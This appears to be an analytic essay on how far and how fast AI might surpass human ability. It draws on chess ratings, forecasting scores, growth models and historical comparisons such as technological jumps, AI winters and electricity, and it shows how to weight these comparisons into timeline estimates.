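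Patents also depend on schools and careers, and a trend among people can't show how far it continues beyond them. Sotala's argument makes it likely that AI could surpass the best humans, but doesn't establish by how much. He found no practical minimum for the time AI would need to become superhuman and concluded that a takeover within days or weeks was plausible, but failing to find a minimum is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

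His best numerical evidence comes from a forecasting contest about world events. The contest used Brier scores, on which a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In the first year, superforecasters scored about 0.125 and other participants about 0.185. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.035, which left little room for improvement. But they were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Their advantage therefore looks modest when measured by score, but large when measured as a threefold gain in how far ahead they could forecast.

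### Chess beyond the champion

Chess has an unusually long record of machines approaching and then passing the best human. The Elo system rates players by their results. A player rated *x* points above an opponent should win this share of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point:

1/(1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means a score of about 76 percent.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates a 1957 chess program at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner, though the source for that figure is weak. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above both Kasparov's peak of 2851 and the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen set later. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558. Programs gained about 43 points a year before passing the human record and 47 a year afterward, so progress did not slow at the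 human level.

Even in chess, the date when computers overtook humans depends on the measure. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, nine years before Rybka's rating, but a 3.5 to 2.5 win over six games doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. The data are also rougher than a smooth chart makes them look. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses figures for the years up to 2019 that its compilers copied by hand from a video.

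TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess* puts today's leading program, Stockfish, at around 3653, which is 771 points above Carlsen's peak. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.2 points in 100 games against it, which means two or three draws and no wins. The same gap separates Carlsen at his peak from a good amateur rated 2111.

That comparison is only approximate, because programs' ratings come almost entirely from games against other programs. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts the total number of notable games between people and computers under tournament conditions over 40 years at only a few hundred. Ratings also vary between lists, and Chessdom's *New record* reports Stockfish at 3707 on another list. A rating gives the odds of winning, so it can't show that Stockfish understands chess some number of times better than Carlsen.

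Chess ratings may also have a ceiling. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If Stockfish drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, it would score 25 percent, and the formula would put the perfect player only 191 points above it. If it drew one game in ten, the gap would be 512 points. Regan, who makes this argument, thought the ceiling might be close. When he wrote, no program on the list that Chessdom cites was rated above 3230. Unless the organisers have changed the scale since, the ceiling was at least 477 points away.

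Two forecasts from 1990 show how hard it was to predict how strong chess programs would become, even with a good scale for measuring strength. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that searching more moves ahead, without more chess knowledge, would not produce a world-class program in the foreseeable future. The team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected a rating of 3400 for a program that looked 14 or 15 half-moves ahead. Deep Blue looked about 13 half-moves ahead and beat the world champion, but its rating on a later chart was only 2700 to 2750. Early experiments had found that each extra half-move added about 200 points, but later ones found that the gain shrank at greater depths.

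### Where more ability stops helping

People already do some tasks as well as they can be done. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could play it better. Computers have proved that checkers, like noughts and crosses, is a draw with perfect play. AI can still do such tasks faster and more cheaply than people, but it can't get better results than a perfect player.

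Chaos also limits ability. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors doubled every two days, a system that started with errors 1,000 times smaller could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings would cancel its advantage. To start with such small errors, it would need far better measurements, which it couldn't get by thinking alone. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that such limits on prediction are limits on intelligence itself. Sotala replies that people may be far from those limits, and that a good player can win by reacting well to events that nobody could have foreseen.

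Missing information limits how low the expected Brier score can go. If an event has a 30 percent chance given everything anyone could find out, the best expected score is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, for both a person and a superintelligence. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman agreed that forecasters have almost no reliable clues to the future prices of individual shares or to long-term political events.

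Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until scientists developed modern meteorology, and AI might likewise find patterns in other things that look random today. In a market, though, trading would soon remove any pattern that several investors' systems could find.

The need for physical experiments mainly limits how fast AI can make progress. If a drug takes one year to design and six to test, designing it instantly makes the whole process only 1.17 times as fast. But AI could also choose better drugs to test. If one tested drug in ten now works and AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines.

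AI can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it did in one year what would have taken 80 years with laboratory methods. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and its predictions leave out details that drug designers need. Fields without such data may have to wait for new experiments.

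### Mathematics

AI may surpass people by more in mathematics than in most subjects, because mathematics needs no laboratory and software can check proofs. The Riemann hypothesis proof that Levent Alpöge developed with Claude has passed software checks, so its reasoning is very unlikely to contain a mistake, provided that the statement checked really is the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding its $1 million prize.

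The proof came earlier than experts had forecast. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, that forecast would imply only a 6 or 7 percent chance by November 2026.

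The proof is harder to interpret as evidence of how far AI might go. A mathematician took part, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. The number of years a problem stays open doesn't reliably measure its difficulty either, since mathematicians work on some problems much more than on others. AI has helped to do something that no person had managed, but the next unsolved problem could be slightly harder or far beyond AI's ability.

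### Research speed and economic growth

Extent can also mean how much AI changes the world, which can be measured in familiar ways, such as by economic growth. A large lead in ability doesn't guarantee a large effect. TechSpot describes how top chess players now prepare with programs that could easily beat them, but still compete against each other.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after its total research effort matches that of all human researchers. Their argument has four steps.

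1. The number of researchers has grown by about 4 percent a year, and technology has improved by about 1.25 percent a year.
2. More research effort speeds up progress, but researchers duplicate one another's work and new ideas become harder to find. With *S* as research effort, *A* as the level of technology and α as a constant, the growth rate of technology is α*S*^0.75 × *A*^−2.4.
3. By this equation, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold during the decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold.
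4. Even in their cautious scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches people's, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

At 1.25 percent a year, a century of progress multiplies productivity by about 3.5. For the same increase to happen in ten years, productivity would have to grow by about 13 percent a year.

The allowance for experiments in step 3 is the weakest part. It assumes that thinking makes up 70 percent of research costs and can replace experiments and equipment fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold and make progress at most 2.5 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design much better experiments, and that fields such as mathematics and computer science could supply most of the progress. But they concede in a footnote that if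 extra researchers become useless quickly enough, even a ten-million-fold increase might not be enough.

Economists' estimates are far lower. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it can affect soon are of low value or hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points, based on tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software.

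These economists are mostly describing a different kind of AI from the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Karger and colleagues removed that difference by asking respondents to assume the same kind. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and can finish years of research in months or days. The economists they surveyed gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

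| Forecast | What AI can do | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks that firms could realistically automate soon | Adds 0.07 points a year to productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | Tasks within reach of GPT-4 and supporting software | Adds 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey | The rapid scenario | American output grows 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s |
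| AI experts in the same survey | The rapid scenario | American output grows 5.3 percent a year in the late 2040s |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Match all human research effort, then keep improving | Technology improves by about 13 percent a year for a decade |

Without any assumption about AI, the economists expected output to grow by 2.5 percent a year, so assuming that machines would outperform people at most tasks raised their forecast by only about one percentage point. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about growth mainly because they expect very capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The final sample had only 69 economists, and people may find it hard to take such an extreme scenario seriously.

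An example shows how both sides could be reasoning correctly. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of all work at almost no cost, people still have to do the other 70 percent, and the economy needs both kinds in fixed proportions. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining work, output rises by at most 43 percent, which adds 1.8 points a year to growth over 20 years. If robots can do the other 70 percent too, that limit disappears, and the economy can grow as fast as robots can build more robots and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to reach this point. The economists in the survey pointed to slow adoption, regulation and shortages of infrastructure, and past technologies also spread slowly.

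Economic output may be a poor measure of how far AI surpasses human ability. When a product becomes almost free, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it, so official statistics can show modest growth even when technology is changing radically.

### The technology of the century

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI will be overall, using a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a technology of the decade, electricity is one of the century, agriculture is one of the millennium and the rise of humans marks an epoch. In April and May 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35 percent chance of being a technology of the century by 2040, a 24 percent chance of being one of the millennium and an 11 percent chance of being one of the epoch. The middle forecast is therefore that AI will be about as important as electricity,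 with a combined 35 percent chance that it will reach a higher level. In the panel's first survey in 2025, that combined chance was 32 percent, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

A "technology of the century" is compatible with the economists' modest growth forecasts, because economies grew at fairly ordinary rates while electricity spread. The 35 percent chance of something larger is harder to reconcile with the panel's median forecasts for AGI, which imply only about a 20 percent chance that it will exist by 2039. Many experts may think AI can matter as much as agriculture without beating professionals at nearly everything. Or the answers may be inconsistent, since one figure is an average and the other comes from medians.

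The wording of a question could also affect the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the institute in which changing how people stated probabilities lowered their median estimate of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. People's estimates for rare events like this are especially unstable, so the effect on Silver's scale is probably much smaller.

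### What researchers can test now

Researchers could test Sotala's claim about forecasting by giving AI systems and superforecasters the same questions at horizons of 100 and 300 days and comparing both with simple base rates. If the best systems still clearly beat the superforecasters at 300 days, people were not close to the limit of prediction. If everyone does about as well as the base rates, missing information is probably the obstacle, at least for current systems.

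In chess, researchers could match the best program against a copy of itself that has ten times as long to think. If nearly every game from the ordinary starting position is a draw, the program is probably close to the limit of chess ability. In mathematics, they could publish a list of open problems and count how many AI solves each year without human help, using software to check the proofs. Publishing the list in advance would stop anyone from choosing the problems after seeing which ones AI could solve. For physical experiments, they could record whether drugs chosen by AI pass trials more often than other drugs, although this would take years.

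The growth forecasts are harder to tell apart using data. For 2025 to 2029, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected output to grow by 2.5 percent a year overall and by 3.3 percent in the rapid scenario. One recession could hide that difference, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be too small to detect. Growth of 13 percent a year would be easy to detect, but MacAskill and Moorhouse predict it only after AI matches all human research effort, so low growth before then wouldn't be evidence against their forecast.

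## Which historical comparisons help

Growth figures won't show for years how far AI will go, so many forecasters look to history for a starting estimate. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and ask how often or how soon the same thing happened. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes being on a team that expected to finish a school textbook in about two years. One member recalled that around 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years. He calls an estimate based on similar cases the outside view and one based on the details of the project the inside view.

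Cases that resemble superintelligence are much harder to identify than teams that resembled Kahneman's, which were fairly clear. People have compared superintelligence with other research goals, sudden jumps in technology and the Industrial Revolution, and these comparisons lead to very different forecasts.

### Ambitious research goals

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that AGI doesn't exist yet. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

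The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such problems, which he used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and implies a 91 percent chance within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year, 1/*N*. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is

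1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v* measures how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Davidson usually sets *v* to 1, and the chance of success within the next *k* years is then

*k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Researchers have now worked on AI for 70 years. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance over the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6 percent. If it was 1 in 50, the chance is 10/129, or 7.8 percent. The 70 years of failure matter less than one might expect, because they only reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Most of the answer comes from the choice of *N*, for which Davidson used four comparisons:

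| Comparison | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious research field set out to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) or 1 in 50 (optimistic) |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers are trying to build today | Below 1 in 100 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

None of these comparisons is strong evidence. The optimistic figure in the first row is based on 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and it leaves out the fields that failed. The conjectures have the best data but are the least like AGI. Davidson prefers a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

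He also tried counting trials by research effort instead of by year. In one version, each 1 percent increase in the total time researchers have spent on AI is a new trial. He calibrated this version to give the same forecast as before if AI research had grown by 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research. But he estimates that AI research grew by about 11 percent a year, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials. This raises his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent, and the ten-year chance given above from 2.6 to about 5 percent.

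Defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the computing used to develop the largest AI system raises the estimate further, to 15 percent by 2036, partly because Davidson also allows for a later starting date in this version. There were about 64 such trials a year between 1956 and 2020, and about 150 a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025. Davidson cautiously assumed that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but Grok 4 cost about five times that.

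Davidson combined the versions into an overall estimate of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices he finds plausible give 1 to 18 percent. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the size of a trial doesn't matter much. A forecaster who thinks AGI had a 10 percent chance in its first 20 years can divide those years into months or decades and get nearly the same forecast.

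A more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that his method ignores all evidence of how close researchers are to AGI. A year in which AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis counts as a failure, just like a year with no progress. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It may now make them too low. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the method doesn't give AGI even odds for another 369 years.

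### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for cases in which a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its trend. It examined 38 trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year, and the next record, five years later, is 200 units higher. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

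They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least 100. Many of these came from short or noisy records, where a point far from the trend is not surprising. Only ten events clearly produced a jump of 100 years or more. Grace (2020) describes all ten in *Discontinuous progress in history*, including nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge.

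The researchers chose trends where they expected to find jumps, so their count is at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The post *A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids that problem by starting from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list. It judges that 12 showed a big jump, and guesses that about four of those would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. These figures are also rough, because they rest mostly on Wikipedia articles and personal judgment.

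In both sources, the chance of a large, clear jump is about 0.1 percent per year, or 1 percent over ten years. But Grace reports that such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in the trends. Many of the records cover centuries in which little happened, which lowers the yearly rate. If AI makes as much progress in ten years as other technologies made in centuries, the 14 percent figure may be a better guide to the chance that AI crosses a given threshold in a jump.

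Measuring jumps in years ahead of the trend also makes large jumps in fast technologies look small. If AI went overnight from 16-hour tasks to projects that take a person ten years, it would be only 3.6 years ahead of the faster trend in METR's time horizon. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate jump, although it might be the most important event in the history of technology. A low rate of 100-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could surprise everyone within a month.

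The cases also show that steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes became faster every year from 1903, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, so the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped. Anyone who followed both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this. AI could produce a similar jump if its research skills improved steadily but it could not work alone until its mistakes became rare enough.

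Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. Chess programs improved smoothly, and the image-recognition system AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in 2012. Before finishing the count, AI Impacts called the default chance of a large jump for AGI "quite low" and found the arguments for treating AGI differently unconvincing, though not decisively so. The Wikipedia-based estimate assumes a 30 percent chance that AI is a technology that jumps and, if it is, a 2 percent chance of a jump each year. Together these imply about a 5.5 percent chance over ten years, but both numbers are described as intuitive guesses.

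### Long stalls

A jump can be followed by faster progress or by a long pause. In 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in growth, at least one such change coincided with a jump, so a jump is often the start of faster progress. But after the Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids within about a century, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, held its record for about 40 years by many measures. It lost money as a passenger ship because there was little demand for such a large ship.

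The aircraft speed record shows how quickly progress can stop after accelerating. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. In July 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71, set a record of 2,193 miles per hour. Air & Space Magazine's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* notes that the record for piloted jets still stood 40 years later. Had it kept rising by 129 miles per hour a year, it would have passed 7,000 by then. The slowdown had begun before 1976, as that year's record was only 123 miles per hour faster than the one from 1965.

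Aircraft could physically fly faster than 2,193 miles per hour, since the rocket-powered X-15 had reached 4,520 in 1967, but going faster was expensive and hardly anyone needed it. Better AI has many more customers than faster aircraft did, so aircraft are a good comparison only if the cost of improving AI starts to rise much faster than what people will pay for it.

Nuclear power stalled differently. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) reports that American construction costs fell steeply until about 1967, then nearly tripled for reactors begun over the next five years, even after adjustment for inflation. Costs rose further for reactors still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. South Korea's construction costs fell over time, so the technology itself can't explain the whole American increase.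 Regulation, accidents and building practices can reverse a trend in one country while it continues in another.

AI funding has stalled before too. In 1966 a US government committee concluded that about $20 million of government spending on machine translation had produced little of use, and most of the funding ended. Britain cut its support for AI after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. Historians usually speak of two "AI winters", from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

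Two AI winters in 70 years imply about a 25 percent chance that another will begin within ten years. With only two events to go on, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 64 percent. Progress can continue during a winter. Chess programs, for example, became much stronger over a period that included both winters, partly because computers kept getting faster. A new winter could do more damage, because today's AI depends on spending that only large investors can afford.

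### Changes in the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with the two times the world economy began growing much faster. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he estimated that the economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 900 years once they farmed. Since the Industrial Revolution it has doubled roughly every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times as fast at the first transition and 60 times as fast at the second. A third acceleration within that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

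Hanson's pattern also gives a rough date for the next transition. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period before the next began. At one doubling every 15 years, a 250-fold increase takes about 120 years, so he thought a new period might begin within the next century. But he had only two transitions to work with, which differ in size by a factor of four, and the pattern doesn't show that AI would cause the next one.

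David Roodman fitted a continuous curve to much the same history in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, a larger economy grows faster because it produces more ideas, and random shocks push growth up or down. The model's equation has the same form as the one for an intelligence explosion, with the size of the economy in place of AI capability. When fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that steady growth may not be the natural state of the economy, though he did not expect output to become infinite.

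World output has grown more slowly since the 1970s than Roodman's model would predict. The early data are also very weak. Nobody measured output in 5000 BC, so researchers estimate the population and assume that most people had barely enough to live on. Hanson's sudden steps and Roodman's smooth acceleration both fit this record, because it contains so few independent observations.

Forecasts based on other curves of this shape have failed. Grace points out that British warships were growing so fast by the mid-nineteenth century that the trend implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the world's population would become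 infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the late 1960s. In each case growth did accelerate for a time, but the curve didn't show what would end the acceleration.

### Slow adoption

People who expect AI to change the world gradually often compare it with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. The share passed half only around 1920. Factories had arranged their machines around a single steam engine that drove them through shafts and belts. To gain much from electricity, owners had to give each machine its own motor and redesign the building.

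The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A hospital, for example, can't let a system make decisions that could harm patients until it has tested the system in practice, however quickly the system passes exams. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades. They also doubt that AI could greatly outperform trained people at some important tasks, such as predicting political events, because chance limits how well anyone can do.

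The slow adoption of electricity is a good comparison for AI in hospitals and factories but a weaker one for AI research. An AI company can use its own new model the day it finishes training, without redesigning a building or convincing outside customers. AI revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI will change most workplaces slowly even if a company builds superintelligence in the meantime, unless that system speeds up adoption too.

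### Who chooses the comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that predicting from past cases, known as taking the outside view, works only when the new case is much like the old ones, as one student's thesis is like another's. When nothing similar has happened, each side can pick the past cases that support its own view and refuse to discuss anything else. Hanson compares AI to the rise of farming and industry, Kurzweil compares it to increases in computer speed, and a skeptic can compare it to failed prophecies of the end of the world. Yudkowsky thinks people should instead argue about what would cause an intelligence explosion.

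Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks causal arguments are even easier to adjust to fit a preferred conclusion. His *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008) recommends testing a theory on familiar cases with plenty of data before applying it to a distant future. Economists have used theories of growth to explain many real changes, but a new theory of how machines improve themselves has no such record.

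Hanson and Yudkowsky have each identified a weakness in the other's method. Yudkowsky's objection applies to Hanson's own comparison, since two transitions are not a large class of similar cases. But disagreements about causes haven't been easier to settle. Economists who model AI research can get either a stall or an explosion from plausible assumptions about how easily thinking can replace experiments.

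Fisher and Severini go further and claim that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how to read history. They describe three possible futures for technology as a whole, much like the stall, steady progress and explosion in models of AI research. They argue that people choose among these futures largely for philosophical reasons. Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil, for instance, used some of the same data on the history of complexity, but Kurzweil saw exponential growth and Modis saw the middle of an S-curve that would soon flatten.

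Modis's method also had problems. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at around 72 percent, but by the time Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92 percent of Americans were online. Even a forecaster who is sure that growth will flatten has to estimate where, and the early part of an S-curve gives little information about its ceiling.

Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This gives some support to the claim that facts alone don't explain the dispute, but the claim is more convincing for the next century than for the next few years. Whether AI research speeds up without more computing power is a factual question, and companies could measure the answer.

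The choice of data can bias a comparison as much as the choice of cases. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader objects to choosing a time window and a measure because they fit a story. Nuclear weapons jumped ahead by about 7,000 years of progress in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The same technology can therefore be used to argue for or against sudden jumps, depending on the measure.

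### Crashes and new kinds of asset

A market crash is a sudden break in a series that people have measured for a long time. Crashes may not be a good model for a jump in AI, but they show how badly a bell curve can underestimate extreme events. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20 percent, which would almost never happen if daily returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent. Researchers later found that large daily moves become about eight times rarer each time their size doubles, so a move ten times as large is about 1,000 times as rare.

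Technology may have even more extreme jumps than financial markets. Grace counts 15 events with a clear jump of at least ten years of progress, and ten of them were jumps of at least 100 years. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore reduced the count by only a third. Much of this must come from the search method, since the researchers were looking for dramatic cases and small jumps are harder to tell from noise. Price moves and technological progress are also measured in different units. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a jump in AI will be small just because most changes are.

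Market crashes don't help predict when superintelligence will arrive, because traders who expect a crash can bring it forward by selling, but nobody can create superintelligence just by expecting it.

Comparing superintelligence with a new kind of asset has the advantage that both start without a history. Bitcoin cost less than $1 in early 2011 and passed $100,000 in December 2024, after losing more than three-quarters of its value several times. In 2011 nobody could have estimated its long-run growth from past prices, although a few months of trading showed that it was extremely volatile. But anyone who picks Bitcoin as the comparison already knows that it succeeded. Thousands of other digital currencies are now worth almost nothing, and a fair set of comparisons should include them, just as a fair list of ambitious research goals should include the failures.

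### Combining the comparisons

The comparisons answer different questions, which is one reason not to choose a single winner.

| Comparison | Date | Stall | Step change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals | 1 to 18 percent chance of AGI by 2036 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Past technological jumps | No estimate | Sometimes follows a jump | About 1 percent in ten years, or 14 percent of progress |
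| Earlier AI winters | Later than the trend | About 25 percent chance that one begins within ten years | No estimate |
| Hanson's growth transitions | Within about a century | No estimate | Economy doubles within weeks or months |
| Roodman's growth curve | Median of 2047 | Recent growth is below the curve | Gradual acceleration |
| Electricity | Effects decades after invention | Slow adoption | Unlikely in the economy |

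For a date, a forecaster can take a weighted average:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

Here each *p* is the probability from one comparison, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Davidson's method, with trials counted in research effort, puts the chance of human-level AI within ten years at about 5 percent. If Hanson's next transition is equally likely at any time in the next century and AI causes it, the chance is 10 percent. The trend in METR's time horizon reaches projects of ten work-years by 2032 at either of its past rates. If that would be enough for human-level AI and only a new AI winter could prevent it, the chance is 75 percent.

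| Weight on research goals | Weight on growth transitions | Weight on the AI trend | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 62% |

The weights affect the average far more than most details within each comparison do. If the first-year chance in Davidson's method were 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 300, his figure would double to 10 percent, but the equally weighted average would rise by less than two points. The 75 percent is also the most doubtful of the three inputs, because it depends on long software tasks being a good measure of human-level AI.

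Forecasters can use recent events to adjust the weights, raising the weight of a comparison that made those events seem likely and lowering the weight of one that made them seem unlikely. Davidson does this when he combines his own versions. Suppose someone in 2022 gave 90 percent of the weight to research goals and 10 percent to the AI trend, for an overall 12 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years. AI then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. If this had a 5 percent chance under the research-goals comparison and a 50 percent chance under the AI trend, the weight on the trend should rise from 10 to 53 percent. The overall chance would then rise to 42 percent.

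This lets forecasters count evidence that success is near, which Davidson's formula alone does not allow. But the 5 and 50 percent are invented, and replacing the 50 with 20 would lower the overall chance to 27 percent. After an event, forecasters can easily decide that their favourite comparison had predicted it. They could prevent this by writing down in advance how likely each comparison makes the next few results.
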